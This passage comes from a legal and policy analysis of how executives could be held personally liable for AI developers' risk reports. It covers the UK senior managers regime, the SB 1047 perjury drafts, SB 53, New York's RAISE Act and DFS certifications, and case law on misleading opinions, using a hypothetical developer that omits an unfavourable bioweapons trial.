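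The ruling removes one obvious defence for a chief executive who approves a document that others have drafted. Staley could not rely on Hoyt's opinion, because Hoyt had based it on what Staley told him. It also did not help Staley that someone else had signed the document. The regulator did not need him to admit that he saw the risk. The tribunal inferred that he did from how obvious the risk would have been to any reasonable professional, and it had to be satisfied only that this was more likely than not. In Richard Scrushy's criminal trial, by contrast, the jury had to be sure that he knew the accounts were false.

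But Staley was the only person at Barclays who knew the facts, whereas a chief executive approving a risk report usually relies on her staff to tell her what the tests found. The ruling would clearly cover a chief executive who approved a reassuring report after a scientist had privately told her about a bad result. It is much weaker authority against one who believed her staff. The tribunal did say that a manager could break the openness and disclosure rules through a fault less serious than recklessness, such as failing to take reasonable care in approving the statements. That did not affect the outcome, because the tribunal had already found recklessness.

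The case also makes the distinction between the British and American models less clear. The FCA relied on the conduct rules rather than the duty of responsibility, and it imposed the penalty for a misleading document. A regulator with a rule of this kind can act against an executive over any important statement she approves for submission to it, without first requiring her to sign a certificate.

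### AI in financial firms, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

British regulators apply the existing regime to financial firms' use of AI. A manager in charge of lending remains in charge of it when a model makes the decisions, and at a large bank the chief operations officer usually answers for the technology. In 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether to add a prescribed responsibility for AI. Most of the firms and other bodies that replied opposed it, and the regulators did not create one. The main objection was that banks use AI in many activities that already have responsible managers. A single AI manager would have to answer for systems that other people chose and ran.

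That objection is weaker for a frontier developer. Its whole business is AI, and testing models for dangerous abilities is a distinct job that it could easily give to one person.

Meanwhile, the government has been making the regime lighter. The Treasury and both regulators consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators published final rules for the first phase on 22 April 2026. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports a widespread wish to streamline the regime without losing its benefits. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes including those to criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and prescribed responsibilities. Most took effect on 24 April. The second phase will take longer because, as CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) explains, it needs amendments to the 2000 Act.

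The government wants to cut the regulators' deadline for deciding whether to approve a senior manager from three months to two. The FCA already decides 94.7% of applications within two months (FCA, 2026). The regulators have also relaxed the 12-week rule, which lets someone fill a senior post temporarily without approval. A firm used to need approval within the 12 weeks. According to the law firm HFW (2026), it now only has to apply within that time, and the candidate can stay in the post until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to the candidate in the meantime.

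### When a warning never reaches the report

An example from Northgate, the hypothetical developer, shows how the two models differ. Suppose a scientist on its risk team writes a memo arguing that the omitted third trial makes the "very low" rating unsafe. She sends it to the head of safety. He thinks the two participants with laboratory training spoiled the trial, and he does not pass the memo on. The chief executive sees only the one-page summary, with its line about an excluded run, and approves the report.

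Under a law copied from section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive would sign a certificate. Her statement that the report was accurate to her knowledge would be true, since she never saw the memo. Her statement about controls would be false if she had no procedure for bringing scientific disagreements to her, or had one but never checked whether it worked. If she had a sound procedure and the head of safety ignored it, she is probably not liable. Although he stopped the warning, the certification duty does not apply to him because he signed nothing.

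A regulator applying a law copied from the British regime would start with him. If Northgate had a legal duty to report every test result that bore on its ratings, and he was the senior manager for risk assessment, the regulator would have to show that the omission broke that duty and that a reasonable head of safety would have prevented it. He could defend the exclusion on scientific grounds, but he would find it harder to explain why he neither repeated the trial with proper novices nor mentioned the disagreement in the report. Under the disclosure rule, he might also have had to tell the regulator about the memo himself.

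The chief executive would also be at risk, because the regulator could argue that anyone in her position should have asked what the excluded run had found.

| Person | Certification copied from section 302 | Responsibility copied from the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety, who kept the memo back | Not liable, because he certified nothing | Liable if a reasonable person in his post would have repeated the trial or reported the disagreement |
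| Chief executive, who never saw the memo | Liable if she wrongly certified that the controls worked | Liable if she should have asked about the excluded run |
| Chief executive, if she had read the memo and believed it | Liable for a knowingly false certificate; prison if the law also copies section 906 | Fine and ban for acting without integrity |
| Scientist, who wrote the memo | Not liable | Not liable, because she raised the problem |

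The British model is better at reaching the person who made the decision, but a case from before the regime suggests that it may not reach that person's superiors. The FCA accused Andrew Tinney, former chief operating officer of Barclays Wealth, of hiding a report that was highly critical of the unit. The Upper Tribunal overturned his ban, but he received a formal censure. Samuel, in *Tinney in the tribunal*, asks why Tinney, who had acted on instructions from above, was the only person held responsible. A certificate from the chief executive would at least leave her with some responsibility. A legislature could require both, with the head of safety answering for the assessment and the chief executive certifying that she had read it and had checked how warnings reached her.

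### What an AI regulator would need

Copying only the duty of responsibility would not be enough, because a manager is liable under it only if her company has broken a rule. If the law merely told developers to publish a risk report, Northgate might have complied by publishing a bad one. A regulator would also need rules on what a developer must test, record and disclose.

The regulator would also need to decide what counts as competent practice. Banks have had decades of supervision to learn what a reasonable risk manager does. AI developers disagree about how to run the tests and when a scientist may discard one. Still, judging a process is easier than judging a forecast, because an inspector can find out whether other developers repeat a contaminated trial but can't observe the true probability of a biological attack.

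She would need access to internal messages and test records to establish any of this. The Staley case depended on emails that the FCA could compel another company to hand over. The case also shows that a regulator should keep good notes. The Upper Tribunal criticised the FCA for failing to keep adequate records of its calls with Higgins, which made it harder to establish what the FCA had asked.

Pre-approval could slow AI development, because major model releases are roughly 110 days apart and a three-month wait for a new head of safety could take up most of that time. The relaxed British rule avoids the delay, but if a developer's head of safety left suddenly, a replacement could oversee testing for 12 weeks before the regulator received her application. The conduct rules would be the main protection during that time.

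Finally, a ban applies only where the regulator has authority. Staley cannot run a British bank, but he is free to work outside regulated finance. A banned AI officer could join a developer in another country, or a start-up whose models fall below the computing threshold, so a ban might not be much of a punishment for someone with rare technical skills.

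## Swearing to AI safety compliance in the SB 1047 drafts and later bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered a law that would have required a senior officer at each frontier developer to swear every year that the company had followed the state's safety rules. An officer who knowingly swore to something false could have gone to prison. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between then and early September. Over that period the legislature changed what developers would swear to, which statements needed an officer's signature, and finally whether any statement had to be sworn.

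The bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, from June, only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks or from a model acting on its own. The early drafts would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' certificates.

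### The oath and the signature in the first drafts

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to first consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding, made before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes others might make to the model.

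A developer that made this finding was exempt from most of the bill's other duties, including those to write a safety protocol and to build a way of shutting the model down. It had to send the Division "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis for that conclusion". A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model, but it had to carry out the other duties and file an annual certification of compliance signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

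The February version of the bill did not say who should sign the certification made under penalty of perjury, and the annual certification that an officer had to sign was not under penalty of perjury. The official summary at the front of the bill was confusing because it mentioned an expansion of the crime of perjury immediately after describing the officer's annual certification.

It made sense to require an oath for the safety determination, because a developer used that determination to exempt its own model from most of the law and no official had to approve it first. If the determination was dishonest, the Division might never have looked at the model again.

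The developer would have sworn to the basis for its conclusion, often a comparison with another model. The bill allowed a positive determination if the new model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Inventing the benchmark forecasts would have been perjury, but making an honest forecast that the finished model proved wrong would not.

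In March Wiener added some protection for honest errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept this clause and the wording of both certifications.

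The clause excused a developer for breaching the rules on safety determinations, but it did not cover the annual certification. A developer that discovered its mistake six months after training was also too late to use the clause.

### How the officer came under oath

Later in April, another draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption". It also changed the officer's document to "an annual certification under penalty of perjury". The added perjury wording would put a named class of executives personally at risk of prosecution for what they signed.

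By 5 June, *Senate Bill No. 1047* contained three sworn certifications. A developer that claimed the exemption before training still had to swear to the basis for that claim. After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model, decide whether it now qualified, and swear to a certification that included its methods and results. A developer whose model remained outside the exemption had to file the officer's annual certification.

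The officer would have sworn to compliance with everything the bill required of developers before, during and after training. Some requirements were easy to check, such as sending the Division the company's safety protocol and an updated copy within 10 business days of a change. Others depended on judgement. The company could not release a model if "an unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm, and it had to take any other measures that were "reasonably necessary".

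The annual certification was also close to a sworn risk report. It had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, give the test results, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if the company followed it.

At Northgate, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, the chief technology officer would have had to report the results of the bioweapons trials in this document. If she had read the results of the third trial but described only the two reassuring trials, a prosecutor could have argued that she had lied under oath, although her lawyers might have replied that each sentence was literally true. If she thought the third trial was worthless, her safest course would have been to mention it and explain why.

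Northgate could also have chosen which officer took the risk. Under the bill, the chief technology officer could sign, so the chief executive, who decides when to release a model, would not have had to. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, requires both the chief executive and the finance chief to certify. But a chief technology officer probably understands the tests better than a chief executive does, and would find it harder to claim that she had misunderstood them.

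### The committee version of June

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that developers would have to judge a model's safety before training it, when they could find out only by training and testing it. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

The first half of the objection was sound, but the second was wrong, because the exemption was optional and a developer without one could train its model under the bill's ordinary safeguards. Still, a company would have had to be very sure of its forecasts to swear to them. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". The committee also doubted that any model of this size should be fully exempt from the law, so its amendments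 removed the exemption and the sworn certification that went with it.

The officer's annual oath remained. The developer would also have had to swear to its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model.

The committee added a useful requirement that the annual certification describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the tests or evaluations done to support the certification, and the contact details of any outsiders she relied on. From 2028 she would also have had to attach a certificate from an accredited auditor.

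At Northgate, the officer would have had either to admit that she had reviewed a one-page summary or to read the results. If she had listed test reports that she had never opened, investigators could have shown from the company's computer logs that she was lying. It is much harder to prove that an officer did not believe a risk was "very low". In the fourth statement of a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, officers similarly vouch for the company's controls, but they do not have to list what they read.

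### Would an honest mistake have been perjury?

The oath was one of opponents' main objections to the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology trade group, argued that developers would have to imagine every harm anyone might cause with their tools and could be charged with perjury if they missed one. It noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

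Chamber of Progress also quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In the example, a hacker trying to break into a wastewater plant writes the malicious code himself but asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email from the plant's IT director. Ball argued that the chatbot's developer might be investigated for perjury, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

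Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model or the harm it causes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed, arguing that critics had misread what a prosecutor would have to prove.

California's perjury law, section 118 of the Penal Code, largely supports Wiener. Chamber of Progress gave the correct maximum sentence but was wrong about what would lead to it. A person who certifies something under penalty of perjury is guilty if she wilfully "states as true any material matter which he or she knows to be false". In Ball's example, the hacker's email does not make anything in the developer's certification false. Even if the developer had certified that its model could not help with such attacks, the signer would be guilty only if she knew this was false when she signed.

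The critics seem to have confused two standards in the bill. Under the June text, failing to anticipate misuse could have led to a civil fine, but only a lie in a certification could have led to prison. The state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the rules, and the company could lose even if everyone there had been honest. For example, a claim to the exemption was "unreasonable" if the developer overlooked a foreseeable risk that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. The fine was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

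The critics had a better argument that they rarely used, based on section 125 of the Penal Code. The section treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. An officer who swore without qualification that her company had met every requirement, with no idea whether it had, could not rely simply on her ignorance. But California courts have long accepted an honest belief in the statement as a defence, even if the belief was mistaken, so the section mainly puts at risk officers who swear to compliance without believing it.

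That may be a good result for an AI developer, because it reduces the advantage of not asking questions. Under section 125, Northgate's chief technology officer would have had reason to ask what "one run excluded on quality grounds" meant before swearing to an account of the tests. She could also have qualified her statement by saying that she had relied on the testing team's summary, so the Division would have known where to look.

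Leaving the decision to prosecutors also carried some risk. In California, the elected district attorney of each county can bring perjury charges. After a disaster, a prosecutor would be under great pressure to blame someone, and jurors who knew the outcome might struggle to believe that the officer had not foreseen it. Even an innocent executive could spend years defending herself. Brookings acknowledged the concern that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the clause.

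But a conviction would have been difficult. Section 118 bars a conviction if the only proof that the statement was false is one witness's contradicting testimony. A scientist who claimed she had warned the officer about the third trial would have needed a memo, a message or another witness to support her. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove, and that the phrase "penalty of perjury" more often serves to remind people to tell the truth.

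The critics were wrong that the oath would have punished honest mistakes, but its defenders had little reason to expect many prosecutions. Any benefit would have come from making officers more careful before they signed. Wiener's supporters spent most of the dispute explaining how unlikely the penalty was, which did not help their case for keeping it.

### The August amendments and the veto

In August, Wiener amended the bill to remove the penalty of perjury, so it created no new criminal liability. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and turned the certifications into "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general. Calvin summarised these changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

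Many of the August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. Brookings attributes the most important one to Anthropic. It prevented the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. This does not show that Anthropic asked to remove the oath, which many opponents had attacked.

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* that passed at the end of August required an annual "statement of compliance with the requirements of this section". As before, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it and describe how they had verified it. The developer also had to submit such a statement within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to ordinary use inside the company.

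| Version (2024) | What the document covered | Required signatory | Penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 8 April | Basis for the safety determination before training | None named | Yes |
| 7 February and 8 April | Annual compliance | Chief technology officer or more senior | No |
| 5 June | Basis for the exemption before training | None named | Yes |
| 5 June | Test results and compliance after training | None named | Yes |
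| 5 June | Annual compliance, with an assessment of remaining risk | Chief technology officer or more senior | Yes |
| 18 June, committee text | Compliance within 30 days of release | None named | Yes |
| 18 June, committee text | Annual compliance, with remaining risk and how the officer checked | Chief technology officer or more senior | Yes |
| August, as passed | Compliance each year and within 30 days of first use, with remaining risk and how the officer checked | Chief technology officer or more senior | No |

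Under the final version, it is less clear how much an officer would have risked by lying. The attorney general could recover a civil penalty from a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill penalized auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in an audit report, but it had no equivalent penalty for the officer who signed the company's own statement.

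Other laws might still have covered false statements of compliance after the perjury clause was removed. Calvin wrote that the statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, which Brookings described as civil liability. But section 115 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office. If a court had treated a statement of compliance as an instrument, an officer who lied in one could still have faced criminal charges. In that case, removing the perjury clause may have changed the politics of the bill more than the officer's legal position.

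Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people were using them in dangerous settings, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not cite the requirement for an officer's signature as his reason for the veto.

### Company penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to suggest a different approach. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main tool.

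SB 53 does not require any officer to certify anything. It bans frontier developers from materially misleading anyone about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law excuses misleading statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

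That defence requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable. If Northgate's staff honestly believed that they could leave out the third trial, the company would still face the argument that no reasonable developer would have done so without mentioning it. Under the June draft of SB 1047, honesty would normally have been enough to protect the officer from a perjury conviction. SB 53 therefore applies to careless statements that a perjury law would not cover.

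SB 53 also covers more than the contents of an annual certification. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, which could include a system card, a blog post or a confidential summary sent to the state. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, which gives someone like Northgate's scientist a safer way to raise the missing trial.

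But the penalty is small. The legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Under the final SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation involving a $100 million training run would have been $10 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Both bills fine the company and impose no penalty on the executive who approved the statement.

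New York has made almost the same choice as California. It adopted the RAISE Act in 2025, and legislators then drafted a replacement for its text. The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's ban on misleading statements and its exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

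A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's addresses, its main owners, and three contacts who must answer the government's questions. The RAISE Act does not require these contacts to vouch for the company's risk assessments. A regulator could ask one of them about a missing trial, but that person may have had no part in leaving it out.

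### A certificate in exchange for protection in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses certification for a different purpose, to limit developers' liability. A developer would not be liable for a catastrophe caused by its model if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

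One of the other ways to qualify is to write a similar protocol and make an agreement that allows a federal agency to test the developer's models. The developer would then file a certification with the state attorney general that the agreement met the bill's conditions. Including a materially false or misleading statement in the certification, or leaving out a material fact, would be a violation.

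Officials could easily check this certification by reading the agreement, but that would not show whether the developer had reported its test results honestly. The bill places the duty to file on the developer, does not require a particular officer to sign, and sets no specific penalty for a false certification.

A company could lose much more under the rest of the bill. If Northgate relied on the ordinary route and a court found that it had ignored its own protocol, it would lose its protection and could face claims for a billion-dollar disaster. That is a stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, at least for a developer that can pay. It is a weaker deterrent to understating risks, because the bill does not expressly require a transparency report to be accurate before the company can rely on it.

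### What New York already makes executives sign

The RAISE Act puts developers under the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), which has required executives to sign annual certifications of compliance with its cybersecurity regulation since 2018. That regulation applies to banks, insurers and other firms that DFS licenses, so training a frontier model does not by itself make an AI developer subject to it.

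DFS tightened the rule in 2023. By 15 April each year, a firm must now file either a certification that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the firm failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing. The firm must base a certification on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance, and keep those records for five years.

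This design avoids several problems in the California drafts. Because two people sign, a chief executive cannot leave all the risk to the technical officer. The word "materially" means that a trivial lapse does not make the certification false. An executive who knows of a serious failure can sign an honest document. Under the June version of SB 1047, an officer in that position would have had to either swear to compliance or leave the company in breach of its duty to certify.

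If a similar rule had applied to Anthropic, an acknowledgement would have been the natural place to report the gap in its bioweapon filters.

DFS has also considered a criminal penalty. In December 2015 it proposed that banks certify each year that their systems for detecting money laundering and screening for sanctions met its standards. It modeled the proposal on Sarbanes-Oxley and wanted the chief compliance officer or an equivalent officer to sign. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certification could have faced criminal penalties.

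The word "incorrect" in the New York text was a serious problem because a compliance officer could reasonably read it as a threat of prosecution for an honest error in describing a huge and complicated computer system. Opponents of SB 1047 later claimed that California's bill posed the same threat, but California's perjury statute excluded it.

After objections from the industry, DFS dropped the sentence suggesting that an officer could go to prison for being wrong. The final rule, issued in June 2016, also allowed the bank's board to adopt a resolution instead of having a senior officer sign, and limited the certification to the best of the signers' knowledge. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office was still a crime under existing New York law.

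In 2022 DFS fined Robinhood Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a share-trading app, $30 million for failures in its money-laundering controls and cybersecurity. The company paid the fine. One of DFS's findings was that the company had improperly certified its compliance with both sets of rules. This part of the case was fairly simple because DFS could compare a signed document with what its examiners found.

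DFS may be able to ask AI developers for something similar without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office decide the form and contents of the disclosure statement. The office could try to add a page on which the chief executive and the head of safety confirm that the company materially followed its framework, or list where it did not. A developer might object that this goes beyond the basic facts the Act requires in the statement. Even if the office succeeded, the Act's fines would still apply only to the company unless legislators added a penalty for the signers.

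## When a certified estimate of AI risk is false

To punish an executive for a false certificate, a regulator or prosecutor must first show that something in it was false. This is easy for some parts of a risk report and close to impossible for others. The hypothetical developer Northgate might make four kinds of statement in its report.

| Kind of statement | Example at Northgate | What would show that it is false |
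|---|---|---|
| Fact about a test | "Forty novices took part in the May trial" | The trial's records |
| Claim of completeness | "This report includes every result that bears on its ratings" | A relevant result that the company left out |
| Judgement about a safeguard | "Our filters are adequate" | Evidence that the signer doubted it, or that its stated basis was wrong |
| Probability | "The yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000" | Evidence of what the signer and her staff believed |

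Completeness matters most for catching a selective report. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's August report, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", but readers currently cannot check this.

A certification that a report is complete needs to specify which tests it covers. A researcher who spends ten minutes trying to get a recipe out of a model has tested it, so an officer who certified that the report included "every test" would almost always be wrong. If she certified only "relevant" tests, the team that dropped Northgate's third trial would say the trial was irrelevant. A workable rule could cover any test the company planned in order to assess one of the dangers in the report, whether or not it finished the test or trusted the result.

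### Statements that are literally true

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath in his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

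A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), because the federal perjury statute punishes people for saying what they do not believe, and Bronston believed his answer. It did not matter that he may have meant to mislead. The Court thought the lawyer questioning him should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question and pressed him.

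Suppose Northgate wrote, "In two trials, novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine." An officer who swore to that sentence while hiding the third trial would have a strong defence to a federal perjury charge, because the sentence is literally true. Nobody cross-examines an executive about a risk report before she signs it, so nobody would have asked her whether there were other trials.

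A legislature can weaken this defence by making the officer answer specific questions. The Court discussed the example of a man who is asked how many times he entered a shop and says five, although he knows it was fifty. He did enter the shop five times, but the Court explained that whether an answer is true depends on the question. If a form asked how many trials Northgate had started, "two" would be a false answer.

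The legislature can also ban misleading statements. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician had told a company collecting his debts for a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that sum, but later took two more loans, bringing the total to $219,000. The Supreme Court held that the law against false statements in such cases did not cover statements that were misleading but not false, and sent the case back for a decision on whether his words were false in context. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this problem by prohibiting both.

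### Opinions under Omnicare

Most risk ratings are opinions. The leading American case on misleading opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares, it told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which does not require proof of intent.

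The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead in three ways:

- The speaker does not hold it. Northgate's chief executive certifies that she believes the risk is very low, but she has told a friend that she thinks it is high.
- It contains a false fact. She certifies that the risk is very low "because our filters screen every conversation", and they do not.
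- It omits facts about its basis, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. She certifies that the filters are adequate, but nobody has tested them.

The false-fact rule could apply even to a company where everyone is sincere. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. An opinion given during that gap would have contained a false fact if it relied on the filters covering all traffic, even if the signer believed they did.

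The rule on omissions is the most useful for risk reports and the hardest to apply. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, explained that investors do not expect a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company might not have to mention the doubts, even if the junior lawyer was right. Northgate could make the same argument about one scientist's memo, but the argument would be much weaker if most of the risk team agreed with her.

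Whether an estimate is misleading also depends on who reads it. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York applied *Omnicare* to the drug company Sanofi, which had been optimistic about the approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without revealing that regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The court found nothing misleading, partly because sophisticated investors know that drug companies and regulators argue about trial design. Members of the public know much less about how AI developers test for bioweapons risk. A law on AI risk reports should therefore specify whether to judge an estimate by what an expert would assume or by what an ordinary reader would.

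Medicare, the US health programme for older people, already requires certified predictions. It pays for hospice care if doctors certify that a patient will probably die within six months. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors does not make a certificate false. The government could prove falsity by showing that the doctor had not looked at the patient's records, did not believe the prognosis, or had reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor could. Another appeals court disagreed the next year and allowed juries to treat a second doctor's contrary opinion as evidence of falsity. If an AI law did not settle whether a contrary expert opinion can show that a certificate is false, developers could face a court dispute between experts over any rating.

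### A certified risk of 1 in 10,000

Suppose Northgate's chief executive certifies that the yearly risk of its models causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Her risk team has estimated 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. Five years then pass without a catastrophe.

If the chief executive's figure was right, the chance of five quiet years was 0.9999⁵, or 99.95%. If the team's figure was right, the chance was 0.995⁵, or 97.5%. The ratio between them is about 1.025, so five quiet years are only very weak evidence for her figure. An outsider who initially thought the two figures equally likely would now give hers a 50.6% chance of being right.

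Statisticians commonly regard a ratio of 20 as strong evidence. Reaching it would take ln(20) ÷ ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.995), or about 610 years without a catastrophe. Ten developers with the same pair of estimates and independent risks would still need 61 years, and by then the models would no longer be in use.

A catastrophe in the first year is 50 times as likely under the team's figure as under the certified one, so it would be evidence for the team's figure. But that evidence would come too late to protect anyone, and it would not prove that the chief executive had lied, because events with a 1 in 10,000 chance sometimes happen.

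The same arithmetic is much more useful for things a company can test repeatedly. Suppose Northgate certifies that its filters miss 1 dangerous request in 10,000, while its engineers think they miss 1 in 200. About 610 independent test requests without a miss would favour the certified figure over the engineers' figure by a factor of 20, and a single miss would be strong evidence against it. An inspector could run that test in an afternoon. A developer should therefore have to certify its safeguards' failure rates wherever it can measure them, as well as the chance of a disaster.

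For the yearly risk, the proof has to come from the company's records. Investigators would look for the team's spreadsheet, earlier drafts of the report, and any figure Northgate used when it bought insurance or briefed its board. If Northgate used 1 in 200 for its own decisions and published 1 in 10,000, a court could find the certificate misleading without deciding what the true risk was. Such a case needs good records. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document their decisions on risk trade-offs and their reasons. They note that aviation software makers must keep documentation throughout the life of a program so that regulators can audit it.

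The numbers can also be used to check whether the chief executive was sincere. If she thinks there is even a 2% chance that her team is right, her overall estimate should be about 1 in 5,000, twice the risk she certified. If she gives the team a 10% chance, it should be about 1 in 1,700. She can honestly certify 1 in 10,000 only if she is almost certain that her experts are wrong, and a lawyer would ask her why she was so sure.

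She might have a good answer, such as that the team had counted the same danger twice or assumed a safeguard would be off when it was on. She would be in a strong position if she had written this down before she signed, but a jury might not believe her if she thought of it only after an investigator called.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

In Anthropic's August report, an uncertain estimate fell close to an important threshold. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version expressed more doubt. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which in effect meant it thought the public report had understated the acceleration.

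This would be a difficult case to bring under *Omnicare*. Anthropic's private best estimate was also below 2, so the company seems to have held the opinion it published, and no one has shown any fact in the sentence to be false. The remaining argument is that the sentence misled by omission, because a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was fairly sure when it was not. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that the company had also warned of early signs of acceleration and growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

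Other informed people expected less acceleration than METR later found. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He adds that in late September Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Claude Opus 5.5 model.

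Better access would not have settled the matter. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked from about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways. A court with every company document would probably face the same range. It could find out what Anthropic believed in August but might never learn the true rate.

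The parties were also measuring slightly different things. In August Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on overall capabilities progress. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

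Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, also shows why a certificate has to define its terms. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour. On her rough assumptions, doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI to make researchers at least four to nine times as productive. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls. An officer could therefore sincerely certify either "AI makes our research twice as fast" or "AI makes our researchers 12 times as fast" about the same company in the same month.

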